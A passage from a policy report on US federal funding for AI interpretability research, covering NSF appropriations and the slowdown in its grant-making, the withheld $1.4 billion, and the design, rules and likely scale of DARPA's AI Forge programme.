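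The fiscal 2026 request would have cut support for students and general grants. NSF estimated that the number of people its programmes supported would fall from 330,100 to 90,000. The number of graduate students would drop from 41,500 to 12,400, and the number of postdoctoral researchers from 5,500 to 1,000.

These estimates cover every field, and students on AI projects would presumably have done better than average. NSF also planned to concentrate its remaining education money on a few subjects, including AI, according to AERA. A doctoral student already on an AI grant might therefore have been fairly safe.

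The proposed cuts were a greater danger to people who had not yet entered the field. Graduate students often choose a specialism after they arrive, and many of the skills interpretability needs come from statistics, software and other parts of computer science. A 90% cut to CISE's work outside AI would have left far fewer places to learn those skills. AERA also reports that NSF would have ended its early-career programme for faculty, which a new professor could use to start an interpretability group.

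Mathematics would have been under similar pressure. NSF planned a budget of $515 million for its directorate for mathematical and physical sciences, including $90 million for AI, $153 million for quantum science and $242 million for infrastructure. These categories very likely overlapped, in which case NSF also counted some of the AI money as quantum research or infrastructure. If they did not overlap, about $30 million would have remained for all other mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy.

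The request favoured computing infrastructure over researchers. NSF asked for $201 million to continue building a computing centre in Texas, which is to have the largest academic supercomputer in the agency's portfolio, and it kept the computing pilot going. Interpretability researchers could have used the computing power, but their work also needs people to design experiments and interpret the results.

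Protecting the AI total would therefore not necessarily have protected interpretability research, mainly because NSF set no share for it and planned to support far fewer people. Interpretability would probably still have lost less than most science at NSF, and an established group with an AI grant would have been in a better position than a group working on operating systems or network theory. Congress rejected most of the cut, so these effects were not tested.

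### Defence research

Unlike NSF's budget, defence R&D would have grown under the request, but only with money from a separate budget law that Congress had not passed when the request came out. It would have risen from $91.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $112.9 billion, or by 23%, according to OMB figures reported by the Congressional Research Service. That total included $37.1 billion in supplemental money that the administration expected from the new law. Without it, defence R&D would have fallen to about $75.8 billion, a cut of 18%.

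R&D outside the Defense Department would have fallen by about 32%, so the department's share of all federal R&D would have grown from 48% to 53% even without the supplemental money, and to 62% with it.

The Defense Department's own accounts for research, development, test and evaluation would have barely changed, going from $143.7 billion to $143.2 billion without the supplemental money. These accounts are larger than OMB's figure for defence R&D partly because they include later-stage development work that OMB does not count as R&D. Figures for defence research in this request therefore vary depending on whether they include the supplemental money and how much development work they cover.

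These totals are a poor guide to interpretability funding. Most of the money goes to developing and testing military systems, and a larger weapons budget does not create grants for people who study language models. University groups that lost NSF support would also have had to fit their research to the Pentagon's goals.

According to the White House supplement, funding for defence AI research outside DARPA would have fallen from $531 million in fiscal 2025 to $394 million in the request. The 2025 figure included a one-off $100 million, and without it the fall is about 8%. DARPA, which reports its figures separately, also planned to spend less on AI.

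## What Congress provided and what agencies spent

In January 2026, Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, a cut of 3.4% rather than the 57% the president had requested. NSF still made far fewer awards that year than its budget could have supported, because it committed the money slowly and held a large part of it back.

### The fiscal 2026 law

House and Senate negotiators agreed on a package that funded NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy. The House passed it on 8 January and the Senate on 15 January, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill* reports votes of 397 to 28 and 82 to 15, both above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The package became Public Law 119-74.

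The table lists amounts in millions of dollars. Those set by law come from COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), and the rest come from the Congressional Research Service.

| NSF account | Fiscal 2025 law | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 7,176.5 | 2,987.7 | 7,176.5 |
| Science education | 1,172.0 | 288.4 | 938.3 |
| Major equipment and facilities | 234.0 | 251.0 | 251.0 |
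| Operations and award management | 448.0 | 355.0 | 355.0 |
| Inspector general | 24.4 | 18.0 | 24.2 |
| National Science Board | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| **Total** | **9,060.0** | **3,903.2** | **8,750.0** |

Funding for the research account did not change, while funding for science education fell by 20%. The fiscal 2025 total includes the $234 million for facilities that the president cancelled. Excluding that money, NSF's budget fell by less than 1%.

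Congress did accept the proposed 21% cut to NSF's operations and award management account, which pays for running the agency and handling its grants. NSF therefore had the same research money as before but about a fifth less to administer it. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* cites an estimate by Senate Democrats that the new budget would support 10,000 new awards.

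NIST received $1.847 billion, of which Congress set aside $662 million for earmarks (outside construction and local projects), APS News (2026) reports. The full amount is 60% more than the fiscal 2025 budget of $1.157 billion listed by Physics Today, but the amount left after earmarks, about $1.19 billion, is close to that budget. AI research, at about $55 million in fiscal 2025, is a small part of either total.

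Congress also tried to stop NSF from carrying out the president's rejected request by moving research money around internally. In a report accompanying the law, it told the agency not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its fiscal 2024 level, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026).

NSF exceeded that limit in all six of its traditional research directorates, including computing, according to *IMHO* (Widder, 2026), a newsletter essay based on NSF's current spending plan. Together, the six directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, compared with fiscal 2024. The social sciences lost 40%, biology 27%, geosciences 22% and engineering 17%. The directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships (TIP) gained 46%, reaching $901 million.

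Widder's figures imply that computing and the mathematical and physical sciences together lost roughly 7%. That cut is far smaller than the 65% the president requested for computing, and smaller than the cuts to the other four directorates. For university researchers, TIP's growth is still a poor substitute for the funding other directorates lost. About 80% of NSF's research and education money goes to colleges and universities, whereas 41% of TIP's fiscal 2025 budget went to small businesses, as the law requires.

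The 5% limit had little force because Congress had put it in the accompanying report, not in the appropriations. NSF also went ahead with a reorganisation that replaced the 37 divisions within its traditional directorates with sections.

### Fewer awards in fiscal 2025

The number of NSF awards had already fallen before Congress passed this law. The agency made about 8,650 awards in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985 and 24% below the average for fiscal 2021 to 2024, according to *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026), an article for an association of research universities.

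NSF committed about $8.17 billion to grants, fellowships and other funding in fiscal 2025, about the same as the year before, according to an analysis by the journal Science that Briefly's *Science* summarises. The journal counted about 8,800 new research grants, down from 11,000. An unnamed NSF employee told the journal that the drop in new grants was one of several deliberate changes.

If NSF spends the same total but makes fewer new grants, it must be committing more to each one or spending more on older ones. This could happen if the agency started paying multi-year grants up front. For example, with $8 million for new four-year grants worth $800,000 each, NSF could start 40 grants if it committed $200,000 a year to each, but only ten if it committed the full amount at once. After switching to up-front funding, it would also still have to pay the remaining instalments on grants from earlier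 years.

The drop in new grants is partly temporary. The number can recover once NSF has finished paying the old instalments, provided its budget stays level. Researchers with up-front grants are also safer, because their funding no longer depends on future budgets. But people who apply during the changeover face much worse odds, and a young field such as interpretability has many new applicants and few old grants.

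AERA reported on 30 May 2025 that NSF had listed over 1,700 terminated grants. A slightly earlier New York Times count, cited in EHN's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*, was more than 1,600 grants, worth about $1.5 billion. Most of the terminated grants were in science education and diversity programmes, so mechanistic studies of language models were probably not a major target.

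The terminations also showed that officials outside NSF's review process could end a grant. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages suggesting that Zachary Terrell, who worked with the administration's cost-cutting team, recommended cancellations. In a May 2025 message, he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants on misinformation to terminate. Projects on how AI systems mislead people could easily come close to that subject, although no evidence links the list to interpretability research.

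### Fewer awards and less money in fiscal 2026

Fiscal 2026 began with a government shutdown. NSF made no awards for 38 working days, from 24 September to 18 November 2025, according to Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks federal research grants. The agency normally pauses awards for about two weeks when the fiscal year changes.

NSF stopped again from 4 to 12 June 2026, with no shutdown or change of fiscal year to explain it. Grant Witness searched the agency's records back to 1960 and found that the last week-long, mid-year pause without a budget crisis before this administration was in 1970.

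Later counts show how far behind the agency was. Agarwal reports the early July figures, and *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports the mid-September ones. Both use Grant Witness data.

| NSF awards made by | Fiscal 2021 to 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | 5,865 on average | 3,744 | 2,179 |
| Mid-September | More than 10,000 each year | 8,600 | 6,200 |

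NSF made about 4,000 awards in the roughly ten weeks between the two counts, nearly two-thirds of its total for the year. This narrowed the shortfall, but the total was still below even the low fiscal 2025 figure. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that contacts inside NSF had described the agency as effectively finished with grants for the year.

The amount obligated also fell, unlike in fiscal 2025. NSF had obligated $6.3 billion by mid-September, compared with $8.1 billion a year earlier. Up-front payment cannot explain this drop, because it changes how many grants a given sum will fund, not how much of that sum an agency commits.

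House Republicans disputed that there was a shortfall. At a June hearing, they said that NSF's total funding for the year was "very commensurate" with previous years (Zhang, 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*). Agarwal writes that NSF officials had also told universities privately that spending had almost caught up with the year before. But Grant Witness's data showed $2.2 billion committed by 5 July, compared with $2.7 billion in fiscal 2025 and an average of $3.4 billion before that. The September figures are also evidence against the Republicans' claim.

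Computing fared better than most of NSF. By early July, NSF's computing directorate, the natural home for interpretability grants, had made 474 awards, 43% fewer than its average of 838 by the same point in fiscal 2021 to 2024. Awards across the whole agency fell by 63%. Computing's share of all awards therefore rose from about 14% to 22%, even though the number of computing awards fell.

Computing awards also fell much more than the directorate's planned budget did, so by July slow grantmaking was hurting computer scientists more than the transfers between directorates were. Some of the delayed awards will have come through in late summer, so the final gap for computing may be smaller.

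One university told the association that its successful NSF proposals were now taking an average of 395 days. Others said payments were late because agencies had lost the professional staff who handled them, and some universities had run out of the internal money they use to tide laboratories over. Long delays are a particular problem in interpretability because the model a team plans to study may be obsolete by the time the grant arrives.

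NSF awarded a record 2,599 graduate fellowships in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before. These fellowships help students enter research, but their future supervisors still need grants to pay for postdoctoral researchers and computing.

### The withheld $1.4 billion

Much of the missing money was still at NSF. The New York Times found that the agency had withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Nature had earlier reported $1 billion. According to Zhang, Nature wrote that NSF planned to issue 46% fewer grants than in fiscal 2021 to 2024, mainly because the White House was holding this money for a project called Grand Research Challenges.

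Congress has not rescinded this money, and it did not expire when fiscal 2026 ended. NSF has two years to commit each annual appropriation, so it can still commit these funds until September 2027. A science policy adviser told Physics Today that waiting that long would break with the agency's normal practice.

The administration reportedly wants to spend the $1.4 billion in NSF research money on AI and quantum computing, among other priorities. UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*, which relays reporting by The Hill and the New York Times, attributes this to two unnamed sources. NSF spokesperson Mike England said the agency had moved the money to invest in its own priorities, in line with the administration's broader initiatives.

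Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, thinks NSF may have violated Congress's power over spending. NSF employees had earlier told her staff that they intended to spend the money and that grants were late because Congress had finished the budget late. The late budget and the shutdown explain some of the delay, but Congress finished the fiscal 2025 budget even later in the fiscal year, on 15 March 2025, and NSF still committed $8.1 billion by mid-September.

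Some people had expected such trouble. In March 2026, Sudip Parikh, who heads the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told NPR that OMB "loves to find ways to circumvent appropriations language" (Riddle, *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*).

The diversion could help or hurt interpretability research. It has already reduced the number of ordinary computing grants, through which most university groups would seek NSF money. But $1.4 billion is more than twice what NSF planned to spend on all AI research in its fiscal 2026 request, and even 1% of it would be a large sum for a small field.

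The money might go to X-Labs, a TIP programme that NSF announced in May. NSF staff told Science that they suspected cuts to their own programmes were meant to free up money for it, according to Eos. X-Labs would pay teams $10 million to $50 million a year through contracts with milestones, Widder writes, and Congress did not mention it in the fiscal 2026 appropriation. Its first calls covered quantum systems and sensing and imaging instruments that use quantum or AI technology, according to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*, and neither topic is research into how AI models work.

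X-Labs also seems too small to explain the whole amount. NSF has announced $1.5 billion for it over ten years, an average of $150 million a year. At that rate, X-Labs would take most of a decade to spend what the agency withheld in one year.

### The fiscal 2027 request and the bills in Congress

The president tried again in April 2026. His fiscal 2027 request for NSF was $3.96 billion, 55% below the new law and close to the figure that Congress had just turned down. NSF expected to make 2,900 competitive awards with it, compared with 7,400 in fiscal 2025, according to AIP. (NSF counts competitive awards differently from Grant Witness, so this comparison holds only within the request.)

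The administration also proposed closing the social sciences directorate. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) again lists AI as an agency-wide investment, which does not reserve any funding for interpretability.

| Fiscal 2027 proposals | NSF | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 law, for comparison | $8.75 billion | $1.85 billion, or about $1.19 billion without earmarks |
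| President's request | $3.96 billion | $0.85 billion |
| House committee's bill | $7.0 billion | About $1.0 billion |
| Senate committee's draft | About $8.8 billion | $1.1 billion |

The NIST figures for the request and the House bill come from *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026). The White House described its proposed NIST cut as 54%, but that figure includes the loss of the earmarks. Without them, the cut is about 28%.

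The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May. It would cut NSF funding for research and science education by 21%, from $8.11 billion in fiscal 2026 to $6.44 billion. McKenzie and COSSA both put the cut to NSF's research account at about 10%, which understates the reduction because the bill would also make that account cover science education, which had its own account in fiscal 2026.

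In its report on the bill, the House committee tells NSF to give priority to research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing, and encourages the agency to study AI's effects on society. The first instruction is broad enough that it could be used to justify funding either interpretability research or the development of military AI systems.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, shows $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST, and mentions AI only in a list of fields where both agencies should keep the country ahead.

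The senators' instructions to NSF are firmer than the House's. According to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, the senators reject closing the social sciences directorate, object that the administration ignored the earlier limits on cuts to directorates, and require NSF to publish its funding calls on time. Timely calls would help, but NSF could still take a year to make the awards.

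The Senate committee will almost certainly not vote on these bills, according to the law firm Akin. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) treats them as a starting point for negotiations. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January. Patty Murray, who is set to lead the committee, wants a short stopgap funding bill so that the new majority can shape the final bills.

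Her likely counterpart in the House, Rosa DeLauro, insists that any final agreement block OMB's proposed rule giving political appointees more control over federal spending. Four senators say they will support a stopgap only if it restricts the use of federal money for the war with Iran. If that dispute leads to another shutdown, NSF will have to stop making awards again.

### How repeated stopgaps affect a new priority

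NSF has had little time to start anything new since the White House's AI Action Plan named interpretability as a priority in July 2025. The agency finished fiscal 2025 under a full-year continuing resolution, then went through the shutdown and a second stopgap, which ran to 30 January 2026. Regular funding lasted about eight months, until the next stopgap began on 1 October 2026. By 11 December 2026, NSF will have spent roughly half of the nearly 17 months since the plan without a regular appropriation.

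The usual ban on new starts can hold up ordinary grants as well as new programmes. Grant Witness found two such pauses in autumn 2024, of seven and eight working days, and attributes them to a stopgap that froze new NSF funding. An established programme can make up for such short pauses later in the year. A new programme can lose more time, because staff may be reluctant to prepare one without knowing whether they will be allowed to launch it.

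NSF has partly worked around this by publishing calls early. In August 2026 it announced a dozen funding opportunities in fields including computing systems, worth $1.5 billion in total and subject to the availability of funds. This money is separate from the X-Labs budget. Researchers can prepare and submit proposals while Congress debates, but they risk smaller awards or none.

NSF may also be able to start new work with the withheld $1.4 billion while its fiscal 2027 funds remain restricted, because Congress appropriated that money for fiscal 2026 and it does not come from the current stopgap. The administration would then have more freedom to choose new projects during a stopgap, but researchers who would have received ordinary grants the year before would have gone without them.

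A full-year stopgap at the fiscal 2026 rate would still give NSF $8.75 billion, which is $1.75 billion more than the House bill and over twice the president's request. A university group that already has an interpretability grant might reasonably prefer this to a new budget, but a group hoping for a new programme could have to wait another year.

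## AI Forge, the programme led by DARPA

DARPA, NSF and CAISI are carrying out the AI Action Plan's recommendation on interpretability through AI Forge, a joint programme that will fund university teams for projects of up to a year. By late November 2026, sixteen months after the Plan, the partners had closed one round of applications and rewritten their research agenda but had not announced any awards.

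### From a workshop to a first round

DARPA began with a workshop in January 2026 for eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. *AI Forge*, the research agenda that followed, presents its challenges as the consensus of that workshop and also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. DARPA's lists of participants include other government bodies but no universities, although universities will do the research.

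The agenda came out on 1 June 2026 with 15 challenges, five each in interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA promised in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), to revisit them every six months. On the same day it issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which was a survey and offered no money. Universities had three weeks to describe their expertise and facilities and to rank the three subjects by interest. Each could send only one response, authorised by a senior administrator.

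DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which it cites as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". The number is weak evidence of that, because answering the survey took little effort and put a university on the list of potential applicants. The rankings would be more informative, since they would show how many universities put interpretability first, but DARPA's summary of the responses omits them.

The first round of applications had closed by 27 August, according to the *AI Forge Research Forum* from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. Universities therefore had at most about nine weeks between the survey's deadline and the end of the round. The survey itself had come more than ten months after the Action Plan.

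### The interpretability challenges

DARPA defines interpretability as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. This is the wide definition, which includes behavioural experiments. Its stated goal is "operational interpretability", meaning tools that help people in military and intelligence roles anticipate a system's failures and oversee its work. DARPA wants researchers to test these tools on benchmarks that resemble real missions.

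The challenge closest to mechanistic research is "Scaling Causal Interpretability for Predictive Diagnostics". Many current methods show only that some feature of the input or the model was associated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms caused the decision and how they will behave under stress. Suppose a model labels a lorry in a satellite image as a missile launcher, and a researcher notices that a feature for long shadows was active. To show that the feature caused the mistake, the researcher would have to turn the feature down and see the label change. To make the finding useful to an analyst, the researcher would also have to predict which other images will cause the same mistake.

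As a secondary use, DARPA says researchers could apply these methods to models trained on scientific data to see whether the models have learned concepts that human scientists have missed.

"Black-Box Analysis of Long-Horizon Failures" concerns systems that fail only after a long series of steps, when the cause may be hard to find. It explicitly excludes access to a model's internals. For example, an AI agent that manages repairs might misread a supplier's message on its second day and order the wrong parts on its twentieth. An investigator could restart the agent from a saved point, remove the message and see whether it still orders the wrong parts. Because language models can act differently each time, the investigator would run the test many times with and without the message and compare how often the error occurs.

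DARPA also wants tools that keep verifiable records of what a system did, so that operators can assign responsibility afterwards. This challenge makes sense for an agency that buys a model from a company and never sees its parameters, but it would not count as interpretability under the Federation of American Scientists' narrow definition.

The automated interpretability challenge responds to a shortage of experts. Specialists currently produce many explanations by hand, which becomes impractical as models grow and agencies use more of them. DARPA wants systems that automatically generate explanations for text, images, audio and other sensor data, and adapt them to the user's job. For example, a pilot might need a one-line warning, while the engineer who maintains the system needs a full diagnosis.

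DARPA acknowledges that automation is risky, because a language model can easily write a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with the real cause, and people may then trust the system more than they should. It therefore wants continuous checks on the explanations. One sensible check would be to use each explanation to predict what the system will do next, and discard the kinds of explanation that predict badly.

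"Agentic AI Interpretability" covers systems that set goals, make plans, use software tools and store memories. The aim is to explain why a system took a whole sequence of actions, whereas older research often focused on why a model produced one word. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, tracing odd behaviour back to a particular part of training, and reconstructing an agent's internal state. A team could look for fingerprints using only behavioural data, but would probably need access to the model to reconstruct an internal state.

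The last challenge in the group, "Evaluation of AI Systems for Scientific Discovery", is an odd fit. DARPA asks how people can check AI-made science when the AI knows more than its expert reviewers. Some results, such as computer code and mathematical proofs, can be checked directly, but others, such as a hypothesis in biology, may take years to confirm. DARPA wants better ways to combine human and AI judgements, tests of whether automated judges are reliable, and packages of evidence that let other scientists trace errors.

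This work is valuable, but it is mostly about whether an answer is correct, not why a model gave it. A reviewer can verify a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. Four of the five challenges are therefore about interpretability in the usual sense, and only the one on causal methods clearly depends on studying a model's internals.

### The second agenda

DARPA and its partners had revised the agenda by late November. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, down from 15. Besides interpretability, they cover AI control, adversarial robustness and a new area called AI assurance, which aims to justify trust in a system and its results.

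Interpretability now has two challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". The work on AI-made science has moved to the assurance thrust, where it fits better.

Interpretability's share of the challenges fell from five of 15 (33%) to two of nine (22%). Part of this drop is only a change of label, since the share in the first agenda was 27% if the challenge on AI-made science is not counted as interpretability. The number of challenges is a weak guide to spending, because DARPA and its partners have not announced a budget for each thrust and could choose several projects on the same challenge.

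The change of emphasis may matter more. Both remaining titles are about failure, one about predicting it and the other about finding its cause. The guiding question for the thrust adds a third task, correcting it. That suits operators, but a good deal of mechanistic research tries to explain how models do ordinary things well, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers. A team doing such research would have to argue that understanding normal behaviour is a necessary step towards predicting failures. That argument is reasonable, but a team that studies failures directly could justify its project more easily.

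### How a university gets funded

DARPA will not make the awards to universities directly. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum through which universities apply, and it signs the agreements with the winners. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Riverside sends the call for proposals to universities in the forum.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
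3. The AI Forge Governing Council selects some of the teams for a Pitch Day, where they present their ideas in person or online.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA leads the council and NSF co-leads it, according to a diagram that the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, showed at a conference in August. The diagram, in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), also includes a scientific advisory board of AI companies and a national security advisory board. The companies had already helped to define the challenges and have an advisory role in the programme, but the council approves the projects.

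AI companies can help interpretability research by giving academic researchers access to advanced models, but they may not be keen on a project that could show their products are less reliable than advertised. DARPA told universities that it would share their survey responses with representatives of AI companies once those companies joined the forum, and warned the universities to leave out anything confidential.

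The limit of one abstract per university is probably the most important rule for applicants. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and robustness has to choose between them before DARPA or NSF sees either idea. Established professors may have an advantage in that choice over young researchers in newer fields. Researchers can partly avoid the limit by joining a proposal led by another university, which does not count towards their own university's limit.

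The rule also keeps the number of applications manageable. GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions in late August. If all of them had applied in the first round and divided their abstracts evenly among the 15 challenges, interpretability would have received 43 abstracts.

The programme restricts who may lead a project:

- Only US citizens and permanent residents may serve as principal investigator (the scientist in charge) or co-principal investigator.
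- The principal investigator has to spend at least 20% of their working time on the project for its full length.
- Only US universities and military academies may apply. National laboratories, federally funded research centres and non-academic federal agencies may not take part at all.

Other foreign researchers may still work on a project, even as its technical lead. A professor on a temporary work visa, for example, could fill that role but would need an eligible colleague to formally lead the proposal. Each foreign participant, including a permanent resident, needs a separate written justification and approval before the pitch stage. Companies can join as subcontractors if Riverside approves, and an independent nonprofit laboratory could probably do the same.

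Project budgets cover salaries, student stipends and tuition, travel, subcontractors and the university's overheads. Applicants also estimate the computing power or model credits they need, but they leave the cost out of the main budget, and there is no fixed ceiling per project. This particularly helps mechanistic interpretability researchers, because their experiments need a lot of computing.

AI Forge does not necessarily give researchers access to a model's internals, because model credits normally pay only for queries. DARPA promises access to "frontier-scale compute and models", but neither DARPA nor GovSignals mentions access to the parameters of closed models. Without a further agreement, a mechanistic interpretability team would still have to study open-weight models, though it could study larger ones than its university can afford to run.

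The results should be widely available. AI Forge encourages teams to release their work under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell software built on it, and allows similar licences with the government's approval. DARPA told universities not to answer its survey if they could not accept shared intellectual property. The work must also qualify as "fundamental research", which in US government contracting means basic or applied research whose results are normally published. An interpretability tool built with this money could therefore be useful to academics and companies outside defence.

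### What the programme costs

In June, DARPA announced a planning range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for individual projects, which it calls Project Ventures. The first round capped requests at $1.5 million per project. Neither figure is an appropriation or an award.

DARPA's programme page gives no total, and the only public figure appears to be the $40 million listed by the Department of War, with no period or source of funds. That would pay for at most 26 projects at the maximum award, before Riverside's costs. Over five years, it would fund about five projects a year, which fits DARPA's forecast of "several" awards annually. If it covers only one year, AI Forge is much bigger than DARPA's description suggests.

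The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists research spending by broad budget line and has no separate entry for AI Forge.

| DARPA budget | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, provided by law | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 366.2 | 357.6 | 387.6 |
| Applied research | 1,519.8 | 2,082.6 | 2,098.8 |
| Advanced technology development | 2,254.3 | 2,219.0 | 2,439.5 |
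| Management support | 268.7 | 129.3 | 113.5 |
| **Total** | **4,409.0** | **4,788.5** | **5,039.4** |

The fiscal 2026 total combines $4,321.5 million from the regular defence appropriation with $467.0 million from the separate budget law of July 2025. The increase requested for fiscal 2027 is therefore 5% if the starting point includes the extra money, or 17% if it does not. The table leaves out DARPA's part of the Golden Dome missile-defence programme, which has its own fund.

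DARPA also changed its budget lines between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, which makes AI spending harder to follow. In fiscal 2025 it spent $353.0 million under "Information & Communications Technology", an obvious place to look for AI research. That line has no money in fiscal 2026 or 2027. The new lines have broader names, such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Emerging Opportunities", and AI Forge could belong to several of them. A programme of its size would normally appear in the more detailed budget justification that DARPA sends Congress.

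The table shows that DARPA could easily afford AI Forge. Even if DARPA spent the whole $40 million in one year, that would be 0.8% of its fiscal 2027 request. It could probably make the programme several times larger without asking Congress for a larger total budget, but it would have to take the money from other work.

NSF's contribution is also unclear. NSF announced the programme as a joint effort and quoted Erwin Gianchandani, the head of its technology directorate, but neither the announcement nor NSF's programme page gives an amount. In Marge's diagram, the council that DARPA and NSF lead provides "management and base funding", but the diagram doesn't show each agency's share. If NSF does contribute, the money may well come from Gianchandani's directorate, whose budget grew in fiscal 2026.

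GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command. Sponsorship could mean paying for projects or supplying problems and data. No sponsor's share of the cost has been published.

The companies are expected to provide model credits and computing power. DARPA has not put a dollar value on this help, and its launch documents do not name the eight companies at the workshop. Any figure published later could overstate the companies' contribution, because a company could value its credits at the retail price even if serving the queries costs it much less. The companies would also benefit from the programme. Marge's diagram lists intellectual property, early software releases and a "talent pool" among the programme's benefits, most of which would be useful to a company.

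No awards were public by late November. GovSignals listed no active projects or published results in August, and DARPA's programme page named no winners in late October. The forum's front page promised a new schedule on 23 October, and the notice was still up a month later. Universities may have received the schedule privately, and the council may have chosen winners whose contracts Riverside was still negotiating. Either way, a 12-month project that had not started by late November would finish no earlier than late 2027.

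### An illustration: $15 million a year

There are no awards to add up, so the funding can only be estimated roughly. If the council makes ten awards in a year, all at the first-round cap of $1.5 million, the total is $15 million. If interpretability receives a third of that, in line with its share of the challenges in the first agenda, it would get $5 million.

This is an illustration and not an estimate of actual spending. The result changes a good deal with the definition and the agenda:

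- Without the challenge on AI-made science, interpretability has four of the 15 challenges and gets $4 million.
- Under the second agenda, it has two of nine and gets $3.3 million.
- If only the challenge on causal methods counts, as a strict mechanistic definition might require, the amount is $1 million, which is less than the cap for a single project.

Ten awards is also a generous interpretation of "several". Five would halve every figure.

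Even the full $5 million would pay for only about 22 researchers for a year, and computing would cost extra. This estimate assumes that universities charge overheads equal to half of their direct costs, leaving $3.3 million for the research itself, and that each researcher costs $150,000 a year, including benefits. By comparison, NSF plans to pay each team in its X-Labs programme at least $10 million a year.

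Still, 22 full-time researchers could do a lot in a small field, especially with computing their universities could not otherwise afford. How much they achieve will depend heavily on whether the money continues after the first year.

### One-year projects and basic research

DARPA justifies the programme's short, mission-led projects by arguing that companies neglect some of the problems that matter most in defence because solving them brings no quick profit. It also says that universities study many subjects with little computing power, while AI companies have enormous computing power but a narrower focus. AI Forge is meant to connect the two through "pre-competitive" research, which rival companies can all use before they start competing on products.

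This argument is stronger for some parts of interpretability than for others. Companies probably have little commercial reason to work out how an intelligence agency should investigate a failure on a closed network, but they have much more reason to understand their own models. A programme meant to complement the companies' work would therefore do best to fund independent checks and research on problems specific to government use.

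DARPA's other reason is speed. In August, Marge contrasted how quickly companies were releasing new models with "multi-year, rigid government procurement". AI Forge plans a new round of applications about every six months, so the agencies can change direction when the technology does. Before the Action Plan, the Federation of American Scientists had similarly warned that traditional bureaucracy could leave federal research permanently behind.

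AI Forge's speed is an advantage. At one university, successful NSF proposals were taking longer on average to be approved than an entire AI Forge project lasts. Short projects also suit much useful interpretability research. In a year, a team can test whether a published method works on a newer model, build a benchmark for explanations, or check whether an automated explainer's output is accurate. If the result is disappointing, the government has lost at most $1.5 million and the cost of computing.

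The focus on missions could also improve the science. Researchers can easily produce an attractive explanation of a model but often struggle to tell whether it is right. Operators need to know when a system will fail, and predicting those failures is a demanding test of an explanation, because a false one will usually make poor predictions.

However, a year is very short for basic research. For the causal challenge, DARPA calls for a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", which no team is likely to finish in 12 months. A doctorate takes several years, so a professor cannot responsibly recruit a new student on this money alone. Hiring a postdoctoral researcher could take up a large part of the year. Groups that already have staff are best placed to win, and they may propose nearly finished work because they can be confident of demonstrating it on time.

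The frequent revisions add another risk. If DARPA keeps to its timetable, it will revise the agenda about twice during each project. Automated explanation was a separate challenge in June, but it isn't in the second agenda. A team could still fit such work under predicting failures, but would have to change its plans to suit the new wording.

The Pentagon also funds related research over much longer periods. In October 2026 the University of Maryland announced that one of its computer scientists, Soheil Feizi, had joined a five-year, $7.5 million defence project on AI systems that combine learning from data with logical rules. One aim is for AI to explain how it reaches its conclusions, according to *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026). A Defense Department programme for basic research by teams from several universities funds the project.

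That project will receive an average of $1.5 million a year, the same as a single AI Forge project at the cap. But five universities share the money, and Maryland will receive at most $1.4 million over five years, or $280,000 a year. AI Forge could give one university more than five times that annual amount for a single year. The smaller, steadier award is better for training students and pursuing an idea that does not work at first, while the larger one is better for an experiment that needs several experienced people at once.

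AI Forge could offer some of both if it let successful teams continue. Universities that lose in one round may submit a revised idea in a later round if it fits the new challenges. The published rules do not mention renewals for winners.

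## CAISI at NIST: a wide mandate on $10 million a year

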